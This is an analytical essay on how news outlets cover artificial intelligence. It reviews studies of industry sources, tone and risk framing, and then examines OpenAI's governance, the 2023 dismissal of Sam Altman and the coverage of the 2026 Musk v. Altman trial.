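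Summaries of the study differ on what its most repeated figure, 33 per cent, measures. The Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gives it as the share of articles that relied on industry sources. The institute's 2019 follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, gives it as the share of unique sources who came from industry, and Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* also gives it as a share of sources. The press release is almost certainly wrong, because the abstract of the original factsheet also refers to a plurality of sources.

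Industry's share of sources can be much smaller than the share of articles that cite industry. If every article cited one executive and two people from outside industry, industry would supply 33 per cent of the sources but appear in 100 per cent of the articles. In the American sample of Vicsek and colleagues, 155 of the 208 articles, or 75 per cent, cited somebody who worked for a company at the time. The British figure is a share of sources, not articles, so comparing the two does not show that American reporters depend on industry more than twice as much as British ones.

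According to the Reuters Institute press release, most of the British industry sources were chief executives or other senior executives. Few of them were probably famous, since most people can't name the head of a company that sells running shoes. The 12 per cent of articles that mentioned Musk are better evidence of one man's prominence, but a mention could be anything from a long interview to a passing comparison.

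*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) separately counted the people mentioned and the people quoted in New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Barakat is a researcher at The Maybe, a public interest firm that works on the politics of technology. People who worked in commercial technology made up 67 per cent of those quoted and 61 per cent of those mentioned. Civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups, supplied 3.5 per cent of those mentioned. *Selective Perspectives*, the longer version of the study, puts their share of those quoted at 6 per cent. Everyone else, including politicians, officials and academics, made up about 35 per cent of those mentioned but only 27 per cent of those quoted.

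Barakat also finds that the newspaper covered Musk and Altman frequently and that the organisations it mentioned most were OpenAI and Google. The three months were not entirely typical, since Musk first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024. Barakat's article does not report the number of stories or a measure of agreement between coders, so it is hard to tell how closely another team would reproduce the percentages.

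Some of Barakat's examples come closer than the percentages to showing that stories about leaders displace institutional explanation. The New York Times reported that a judge had dismissed a lawsuit by Musk's company X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies abuse on social media. The reporter quoted the centre's chief executive on its right to do research, then moved on to Musk's other lawsuits. Barakat would have preferred a discussion of how platforms were restricting researchers' access to data. The continuing story about Musk took up space that could have gone to that explanation. But this is one article, and Musk's record of suing people may have been relevant to it.

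Barakat found a similar dependence on industry in the articles' wording. Reporters tended to call company employees "experts" and presented people from universities or civil society as sceptics, in one case labelling a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The word "chatbot" appeared 180 times, while "large language models" and "natural language processing", the technologies behind chatbots, appeared fewer than 20 times. This suggests that the articles explained little of the technology, although a reporter can explain how a chatbot works without using either term.

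Industry supplies most of the sources in Indonesian AI news, as it does in Britain and the United States. Tuasikal (2024) modelled *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* on the British study and analysed 777 articles that five Indonesian news sites published in the first half of 2024. Of 1,025 sources, 55.6 per cent came from business, 16.4 per cent from government and 13 per cent from universities. The industry was the topic of 58.9 per cent of the articles, close to the British figure. Another 23.5 per cent dealt with effects on society and labour, and 16.2 per cent with misuse and regulation. The sites averaged 1.3 sources per article, so many readers saw only one source, usually a company.

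Tuasikal also cites earlier American figures of 64.7 per cent for business sources, 29.1 per cent for scientists and 23.6 per cent for other experts. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so they are probably shares of articles. According to Nielsen, researchers found that the Canadian press covered AI more as business than as science and that established outlets included very few critical voices.

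Headlines are a better measure of prominence than passing mentions, because many people read nothing else. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. The organisations that stood out were Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI developers depend on. The people who stood out were technology chief executives and, less expectedly, some political figures. Automatic sorting of the headlines by topic produced five main themes. Two were about money (stocks and investment, and market growth), and none was about leaders. A headline about Nvidia's share price, for example, is industry news that need not involve the company's founder.

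### The scholars reporters call

The most direct evidence that AI news concentrates on a few individuals concerns academics. The ten AI scholars whom the news mentions most take up 70 per cent of the media space in Britain and the United States, while the scholars with the most academic citations get very little coverage. Later writers have not always reported this finding correctly. Ryazanov and colleagues, for instance, attribute the 70 per cent to the ten most cited scholars.

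For the 2019 follow-up, the Reuters Institute researchers used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the same number in the United States. They then searched for the names in 34 British and 80 American outlets, going back to 1980. The ten most mentioned scholars in each country received 76.9 per cent of the mentions in Britain and 70 per cent in the United States, but only 9.1 and 7.9 per cent of the academic citations. The ten most cited scholars in each country received 7.5 and 3.6 per cent of the mentions, and more than half of all the scholars received none.

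The top ten in any group normally get more than an equal share of attention, but news coverage was far more concentrated than academics' citations of each other. The ten most cited British scholars received 27.4 per cent of the citations in their group.

Scholars with ties to industry were mentioned in the news more often than other scholars. The 16 per cent with a company affiliation received 64.8 per cent of the mentions but 18.3 per cent of the citations. Companies' press offices may have generated this coverage, but companies may also have hired academics who were already well known. Only twelve scholars in the two countries had more than 30 mentions. Nine of them had strong industry ties, and two were philosophers.

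These results show that reporters rely on a narrow group of people, which differs from personality-centred coverage. Reporters return to scholars who speak well and answer quickly, and such a scholar may clearly explain why a neural network fails. The researchers counted names in articles but did not code what the scholars talked about.

### Sources and tone

If industry sources shaped the news in their favour, articles that cited them would be more positive. Vicsek and colleagues found that they were:

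| People cited in the article | Articles | Mainly about costs | Mainly about benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current company staff | 155 | 30.3% | 51.0% |
| Experts outside companies | 134 | 34.3% | 43.3% |
| Government and politicians | 35 | 62.9% | 14.3% |
| Former company staff | 32 | 56.3% | 31.3% |
| Activists | 8 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Articles can appear in more than one row. The outside experts were more positive than one might expect, apparently because many of them were describing systems they were building themselves. Vicsek and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the people in an article had a stake in the product under discussion, regardless of whether they worked for a company or a university. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake, 71 per cent were mainly positive, compared with 12 per cent of those that cited nobody with a stake.

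The gap is large, but the choice of sources probably explains only part of it, because the subject of a story also affects whom reporters quote. A reporter who has decided to write about biased software will look for activists and former employees, while one writing up a product launch will call the company.

Reporters can also disagree with the people they quote. Among articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 21 per cent focused mainly on its drawbacks, because the journalists added their own criticism. The share was 38 per cent in The New York Times and 7 per cent in The Wall Street Journal. An article that quotes only Altman may therefore be an attack on him, but a researcher who only counts quotations would classify it as dominated by industry.

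### Whom the news holds responsible

Shanto Iyengar's experiments concerned whom viewers blame after watching the news. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) studied whom the newspapers themselves blame. They recorded which ethical concerns The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal raised about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and whom the newspapers held responsible for creating and solving them. The newspapers placed responsibility at the societal level more often than at the individual level.

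This result counts against the critics of personality-centred coverage. If these newspapers mostly explained AI through the characters of a few men, they would probably hold individuals responsible more often. The result is not decisive, however, because the individual could be a student who cheats with a chatbot or the chief executive who released it, and blaming the student has nothing to do with coverage of leaders. A profile can also imply that everything depends on its subject without containing a sentence that a coder could mark as assigning responsibility.

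João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics had assumed. All three newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. Magalhães thinks this sense of inevitability served the interests of large technology companies, and that the newspapers should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

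This account includes many more people than a few founders and is explicitly political. Yet it could leave readers as badly informed about responsibility as a profile would, which may exaggerate how much one person decides. Presenting progress as inevitable can hide the fact that anyone decides at all. Readers who believe that AI will arrive whatever happens have little reason to ask who approved a particular release or which law might have delayed it.

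### Hype and caution

Most research on AI news before ChatGPT found it favourable. Nielsen cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found that most of the 30 studies it covered reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Vicsek and colleagues found that in the year before ChatGPT, more articles stressed benefits (46 per cent) than costs (37 per cent), but grand claims about the future were rare. These claims often filled only a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry with a stake in the product. Disappointment with AI was more common than such claims. Ninety per cent of the articles focused on the present, and over half mentioned limits to what AI could do.

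Twenty-seven per cent of these articles raised concerns about power, regulation and oversight, and 25 per cent discussed bias or inequality, topics that leaders are said to crowd out. The Washington Post, the most critical of the three newspapers, covered regulation and ethics more than The New York Times did. But a mention of regulation may be only one sentence long, and the sample ends before ChatGPT made Altman famous.

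Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, analysed a later and larger sample of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models, from OpenAI and Google, to summarise the moral of each story in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. Human readers checked a sample of 100 articles and judged at least 82 per cent of each model's keywords relevant. However, the two models' rankings of the most common keywords overlapped only modestly.

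The keywords that distinguished North American coverage included "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", while "progress", "prosperity" and "cooperation" were less common there. "Greed" explains harm through motive, as personality-centred coverage does, but the keywords do not show whether stories attributed it to companies or to their founders.

North American news was also more negative in general. About 33 per cent of its articles on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. Among articles that mentioned AI without being about it, the North American figure was higher, at 41 per cent. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for each article's tone, North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. That adjustment may remove too much, since warning about AI is part of what makes an article negative. Still, the negativity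 of articles that weren't about AI suggests that much of the caution was a habit of North American journalism rather than a special fear of AI.

Results on tone also vary with what researchers measure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, 18.3 per cent of headlines were positive and 5.1 per cent negative. The agency Be Broadcast examined more than 80,000 segments and judged 52 per cent of AI coverage on British radio and television alarmist, according to Prolific North's *80,000 mentions and most are negative*. Broadcasters may be more alarmist than headline writers, but Be Broadcast sells advice on broadcasting and so has a reason to present broadcast coverage as a problem. Neither result shows whether the news explained the risks well, since a frightening radio segment might describe a security failure in detail and a story with a cheerful headline might explain a new law well.

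### Which risks the news covers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, found that existential risk was a minor subject in AI news. They collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 that reported a negative impact. Warnings from famous people have mostly concerned machines that escape control or wipe out humanity, so the finding suggests that those warnings did not take over the coverage.

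Of those 16,312 articles, 50.6 per cent covered societal risks, mainly economic harm and deception, and 32.9 per cent covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 per cent and environmental damage in 1.9 per cent. An article could count under more than one heading. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 per cent).

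The people who warn of extinction had therefore not pushed ordinary harms out of the news. The study covers the spring of 2023, when the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction all made headlines. Allaham and colleagues counted a front-page report and a short item equally, so existential risk may still have dominated the most prominent stories. They also could not retrieve most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented.

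Allaham and colleagues also excluded two categories on which this debate most needs evidence, AI governance and "structure and power". Two of the researchers first sorted 1,060 impacts by hand into twelve broad categories, with an alpha of 0.97. GPT-4o then sorted the same impacts, and the team kept only the six categories for which it found at least 70 per cent of the cases that people had found.

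This was a reasonable decision, since a count that misses many cases would mislead. But these categories are the closest to institutional and structural explanations, and a reader of the final percentages could easily conclude that the news had ignored them. Large automated studies can easily detect words like "extinction" or "deepfake", but they will tend to undercount accounts of how investors' expectations shorten safety testing, because such accounts may contain no distinctive term.

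### Leaders and danger after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues came closest to testing textual displacement when they compared AI news from the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. Their software labelled each sentence about AI by the situation it described, such as a statement, a warning or someone leading an organisation. Sentences about leadership, which typically named a chief executive, a politician or a head of state, became relatively more common after the release. So did statements, although some of the new speakers were chatbots.

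Leaders took a larger share of the coverage, and the share of articles containing the language of danger also rose, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. The monthly number of articles rose from 132 to 842 over the same period, so the number containing such language went from roughly 300 in the first half-year to more than 2,200 in the second.

More talk of danger does not necessarily mean more explanation of it. Two annotators read 200 sentences from each period that contained the language of danger. The share referring to vague or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one annotator's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. References to concrete dangers such as fraud and abuse also increased. Ryazanov and colleagues did not check whether the vague sentences came from articles about leaders, so it is unclear whether famous people's general warnings made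 the coverage vaguer. They also did not code whether an article explained a danger through technology, institutions or competition.

Other researchers have examined related themes without coding personality as a frame. Barakat found a recurring story of heroes and villains, but the opponents were Anthropic and OpenAI, the United States and China, or humans and machines. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) traced how ChatGPT came to be hyped, using interviews and blog posts by prominent Silicon Valley figures, company websites and New York Times articles. Bareis attributes the hype to the interaction between privileged promoters and a media frenzy. This argument concerns how leaders' words spread and does not establish what the same newspapers would otherwise have published.

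The displacement claim holds that AI leaders are prominent in the news and that attention to them leaves less room for other explanations. There is good evidence that the industry is prominent, but the evidence for individual leaders is patchier. Industry people supply a large share of the voices in AI news in Britain, the United States and Indonesia, and Musk and Altman stand out among them. Some examples, such as the article on X's lawsuit, suggest that this attention does leave less room for other explanations, but there is no adequate count of how often this happens.

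### A direct test of displacement

A direct test would have to count technical, institutional and structural explanations separately from appearances by leaders. Coders would also need a rule for deciding when a sentence treats personality as a cause. "Altman paused training" reports a decision, while "Altman paused training because he wanted to look responsible" explains it through his motives. A coder who marked both as personality-centred would greatly overcount such coverage.

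It is harder to estimate what outlets would have published without the leader story. One approach is to count each outlet's structural and institutional articles in weeks when a quarrel between founders breaks out, and compare that count with the outlet's usual number. If the count falls and does not recover in the following weeks, the quarrel has displaced those articles. The count might instead rise, because a quarrel that reaches court can give reporters documents about how a company works.

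Researchers could also compare similar events at different companies, such as a security failure at OpenAI and one at a developer whose chief executive few readers could name. If coverage of famous leaders displaces other explanations, the articles on OpenAI should spend fewer paragraphs on what failed and who had to approve the system. OpenAI would probably receive more coverage, so the comparison has to include the number of explanatory articles as well as their share. Outlets reprint the same agency reports. Coders would therefore have to count each report once to measure how much journalism was produced, and count every copy to measure what readers were likely to see.

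## Two fights for control of OpenAI: the 2023 dismissal and the 2026 trial

Quarrels between founders, of which OpenAI has had two, are a good place to look for displacement because they give reporters both famous people and company documents to write about. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned to his job within days, and in the spring of 2026 Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company came to trial. The people involved had plenty of reasons to dislike one another, but they were also fighting over OpenAI's unusual legal structure, and both quarrels are hard to understand without it.

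### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. Nonprofits have no owners and cannot sell shares, which became a problem once OpenAI's leaders realised how much computing power they would need. In 2019 they set up a company under the nonprofit to raise money from investors. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that was to go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees had to sign agreements that the company's duty to its mission came before their financial interests, a warning OpenAI put in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork.

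The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A majority of directors could add or remove board members. The directors also decided when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and they answered only to themselves, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article published during the November 2023 crisis. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

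The directors had the legal power to overrule everyone, but in practice they needed investors' money, Microsoft's computers and a chief executive who would tell them what the company was doing.

By late 2024 investors wanted more conventional terms. They put in another $6.6 billion on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company. OpenAI's board wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors at this scale "need conventional equity". OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the company. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by a coalition of critics, says the plan would have left a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and the company completed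 a different restructuring in October 2025.

| | From 2019 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, which appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped, through ordinary shares |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the caps | A 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |

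Delaware's conditions for accepting OpenAI's recapitalization appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. In an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit also promised to give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission or in who controls the company.

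Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, claimed that no other company in the industry had governance so focused on its mission. Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board, so he is not neutral, and the board's membership gives a reason to doubt his claim. OpenAI's *Our structure* names eight directors of the nonprofit, including Altman. At the time of the restructuring, all but Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so the nonprofit's directors, who were supposed to oversee the company's, were mostly overseeing themselves. OpenAI committed to removing a second director from the company's board within a year.

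Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. By one account, its directors tried to do so in 2023 by dismissing Altman.

### The dismissal as a clash of people

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board, and he resigned from the company.

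When the dismissal is told as a clash of people, the story starts with an academic paper Toner had written about the risks of AI research. Altman reportedly complained to her that it was too critical of OpenAI and too kind to its rival Anthropic, then allegedly tried to force her off the board. According to reports collected in CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), Toner and Sutskever took this as evidence that he did not have OpenAI's best interests at heart. After the dismissal, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman. Within three days more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. He did, and three of the four directors left the board.

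Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, reported that people in the industry were likening Altman's dismissal to Apple's loss of Steve Jobs in 1985. That comparison casts Altman as a visionary and the directors as too dull to see it, though according to the headline the leading theory was "a different story". On 20 November Fortune ran one article about a "poker move for the ages" by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and another about Musk's jokes at Altman's expense.

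### The dismissal as a test of the structure

The board said that Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". CJR shortened the charge to "less than candid", which left out why candour mattered. If the chief executive misled the directors, they could not use the control that the 2019 structure gave them, so a reporter could hardly explain the dismissal without discussing Altman's honesty.

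The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make 700 employees stay or stop Microsoft from hiring them. If those employees had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a nonprofit with almost nobody left to do its research. Many employees also held equity, so they had a financial reason to want the company to survive, as well as any loyalty they felt. According to the employees' letter, the board had told the company's leaders that allowing it to be destroyed could be "consistent with the mission". Investors had signed papers putting the mission ahead of their returns, and a director who thought the company was becoming dangerous could read those papers as supporting the board's position, though most businesspeople would find it absurd.

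It is hard to say how much of the outcome depended on Altman himself. A less popular chief executive might not have had the support of hundreds of employees, but any successor would have depended on Microsoft's money and computers.

Academic writers have mostly preferred structural explanations. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a legal paper, attributes the episode to a contradiction between OpenAI's nonprofit purpose and its need for capital. To the extent that the episode reflected a debate about existential risk, the paper calls it "a victory of the capitalists over the catastrophists". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's own public language, concludes that governance arrangements are unsound if they give way to pressure.

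Both readings may oversimplify the directors' motives. In testimony played at the 2026 trial, McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", a concern that could arise at any company. She also connected those doubts to safety, saying that the stakes were going to get much higher, but this does not make the dismissal a vote between capitalists and catastrophists.

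Reuters reported that a research advance called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), a system apparently able to do basic mathematics, might also have contributed to the dismissal. Several sources soon cast doubt on this. A technical explanation can be less accurate than one about a row between two colleagues.

Readers who wanted an account of OpenAI's structure could find one quickly. On the evening of the dismissal, The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* page carried a report that OpenAI's leaders had split over AI safety. Fortune published an article on five governance mistakes at OpenAI on the same day as the article on Nadella's poker move. CJR linked Toner's quarrel with Altman to the company having two masters, which it attributed to the cost of computing. It also cited Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's report in The Atlantic that ChatGPT's success had worsened existing divisions because OpenAI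 now had customers to serve.

Nobody seems to have published a content analysis of the dismissal coverage, so it is unknown how common such reporting was. The articles that Ryazanov and colleagues analysed end about half a year before the dismissal. The closest substitute is the GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year*, which counts mentions of OpenAI or Altman on American cable television. The dismissal produced the year's largest burst of mentions, and business channels had more mentions than general news channels did. But the count does not distinguish a discussion of the board's bylaws from a comparison with Steve Jobs.

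### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. His main claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for its intended purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had broken this duty and enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop OpenAI from restructuring while the case went on. She thought it "a toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake if OpenAI converted unlawfully.

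Musk asked the court to take up to $134 billion from the defendants, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo past transactions where necessary. Shortly before the trial, he said none of the money should go to him. If he had won everything, a judge would have decided who ran one of the leading AI companies and what legal form it took.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in the last week of April 2026. Musk testified first and summed up his case as "It's not OK to steal a charity", according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's side replied that he had wanted to control it himself. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that in 2017 the founders had considered a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would hold a majority interest and appoint four of twelve directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would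 have had one seat each. Musk told the jury that his majority would have shrunk quickly.

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's account of a conversation from those negotiations. Altman recalled that the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, and Musk answered that perhaps he should pass it to his children. The exchange is a good anecdote about Musk, but it also raises a serious question of governance, because few rules prevent one person from owning a leading AI company and leaving it to his family.

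Much of the rest concerned whether Altman was honest. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Sutskever, Toner and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, so the 2023 dismissal became evidence in the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that its correspondent had seen no document that settled the matter two weeks into the trial, and that the judge said the case would depend on which witnesses the jury believed.

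On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, all nine jurors decided the case on a narrower question, finding that Musk had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that the law gave him three years to sue and that the jury found he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. The Decoder (2026) reported that she found substantial evidence for it and that Musk said he would appeal.

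The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations or broken their promises. Anyone who learned only that Altman had beaten Musk could easily conclude that a court had approved OpenAI's conversion. Some reporters tried to prevent this mistake. Goldman (2026), for example, stated in the second paragraph of *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury had not ruled on the merits.

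### Roth's 104 articles

The fullest criticism of the trial coverage is Roth (2026), *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, an opinion article published on the left-wing news site Truthout a month after the verdict. It argues that major newspapers treated the trial as a fight between two powerful men and left the public out of it. Andy Lee Roth is editor-at-large at Project Censored, which monitors the American press. He took his examples from 104 news articles about the lawsuit in ProQuest's U.S. Major Dailies, an archive of large newspapers.

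The papers regularly called Musk and Altman "titans" and the case a "blockbuster". A source told The Washington Post to expect "the landing of the Hindenburg on the deck of the Titanic". According to Roth, much of the coverage was about the men's personalities, their power struggle and even the clothes they wore to court, along with the financial stakes for OpenAI and Musk's company xAI. The New York Times said the trial mattered partly because it showed how two men with a combined fortune of over $670 billion behaved under extreme pressure. The Wall Street Journal predicted that the following weeks and months would "define Altman's legacy". After the trial, the Post quoted a lawyer as saying Altman had gone "toe-to-toe with the world's wealthiest man and won".

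According to Roth, reporters often wrote that the case would shape the future of AI, but they almost never asked whose future, or how AI was shifting power in society. He also faults them for not showing how journalists and ordinary people might have a say in the technology. He found one exception, a New York Times report in which Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that AI was "less regulated in America than sandwiches" and that trials were all the country had for now.

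Similar examples are easy to find in outlets he did not quote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* both used the phrase "bickering billionaires", though they may have taken it from the same agency. *Musk v. Altman was peak Silicon Valley theatrics*, a podcast episode from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, likened the case to a soap opera, with backstabbing, secret diary entries and pleading text messages.

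Roth does not provide a content analysis. He gives no search terms, coding rules or counts, and uses phrases such as "heaps of" coverage and "almost never" instead of percentages. Readers therefore cannot check how many of the 104 articles mentioned clothes, or whether those that described Altman's suit also explained the nonprofit's powers. Some of the most colourful lines came from people whom reporters quoted. Including those quotes was still an editorial choice, but a coder might want to record them separately. Roth also recommends a guide for journalists from his own organisation, Project Censored, as part of the remedy, so the organisation has an interest in the complaint.

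### What the court shut out

Before the jurors entered on the opening day, Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, had said that everyone could die because of AI. She answered that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands either, and that this did not matter to the case, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. Roth quotes her warning to the lawyers and writes that the press behaved as if it applied to them too.

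Roth is right that it did not. A newspaper can print an explanation of AI risk next to a report from court. But the reporters in the courtroom were covering a case that the judge had narrowed to a few legal claims, which depended heavily on what the founders had promised one another and who was telling the truth about it. Much of the attention to character that Roth dislikes was therefore attention to the evidence, though this does not justify the reporting on clothes.

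The testimony of the computer scientist Stuart Russell showed how little room the court had for structural explanations of AI risk. Musk's side called him as an expert at $5,000 an hour. He testified that the first company to reach AGI would gain a large and growing lead, and that the resulting "winner take all" struggle was a threat to humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* pointed out that none of this showed OpenAI had broken a particular promise. Although his explanation of the danger was probably the best the jury heard, it hardly helped them decide the case.

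Reporters could still use it. The Associated Press gave the subject its own story, which SecurityWeek also ran as *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. The story covered Russell's argument about competition and his list of present harms, including discrimination, lost jobs and misinformation. It also reported the judge's observation that Musk, despite his fears, was building a company in the same business. Roth's statement that the establishment press did not get into these issues is therefore too sweeping, although an archive of major newspapers could miss an agency story like this one.

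His sample also cannot show displacement, because he looked only at articles about the lawsuit. The newspapers may have covered AI and power in other articles during the same three weeks.

### What the trial made public

The best reporting on governance came from local journalists. Bay City News, a regional agency, covered the trial day by day for Local News Matters, and other local sites republished the reports. Piedmont Exedra carried the report for the eighth day, when the jury heard from a former safety employee, a former director and an expert on nonprofits, and the line to get into the courtroom was the shortest since the trial began.

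Musk's lawyers hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert witness. He explained that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who manage the organisation rather than managing it itself. One of its most important tasks is to choose and judge the chief executive, and it may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Readers who had followed the events of 2023 as a power struggle could learn from this testimony what the directors thought their job was.

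Schizer also criticised OpenAI, but only on the assumption that Musk's lawyers could prove certain allegations. One was that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The report made the assumption clear, but a headline writer could easily have left it out.

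Local News Matters also reported the reply from OpenAI's experts. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, examined the 100 largest American charities and found that 92 per cent had for-profit subsidiaries. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, said that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had offered some opinions without supporting numbers. Readers of both reports could learn more about the arguments for and against OpenAI's structure than they could from the verdict.

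The witnesses from inside OpenAI added details that outsiders could not easily have obtained. McCauley described a board that relied on the company's leaders for information and had stopped trusting what they told it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on preparing for the risks of AGI, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. She left after OpenAI decided to dissolve her team. She also mentioned the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had worked on keeping AI under human control, but Wired had already reported that in May 2024.

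The trial also exposed Brockman's private journal and the founders' text messages and emails, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. These encouraged the soap-opera coverage, but they were also among the best available records of how a charity came to own part of a company that KTVU said was worth $852 billion.

Some testimony combined gossip with institutional history. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's "chief futurist", described a 2018 meeting at which Musk told employees he was leaving the board because he wanted to build AGI faster on his own. Several safety staff asked whether this would start a race. When Achiam told Musk that such a race would be unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass". Achiam's colleagues later gave him a small trophy of a golden jackass, with an inscription urging him to remain one for safety. The Bay City News report covered the disagreement about safety as well as Musk's temper,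 so readers learned that OpenAI staff had foreseen a dangerous race years before ChatGPT.

The trial therefore made more information about OpenAI as an institution public, whether or not most reporters used it. Without the quarrel, Bay City News would have had no sworn account of the 2023 dismissal to report. Far more people may still have read about the billionaires than about Schizer's testimony.

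### Contest frames in election news

Roth also writes that covering elections as a "horse race" leaves the public uninformed and distrustful of both politicians and news outlets, and that covering AI as a contest has the same effects. He has good evidence for much of the claim about elections but offers none for the claim about AI.

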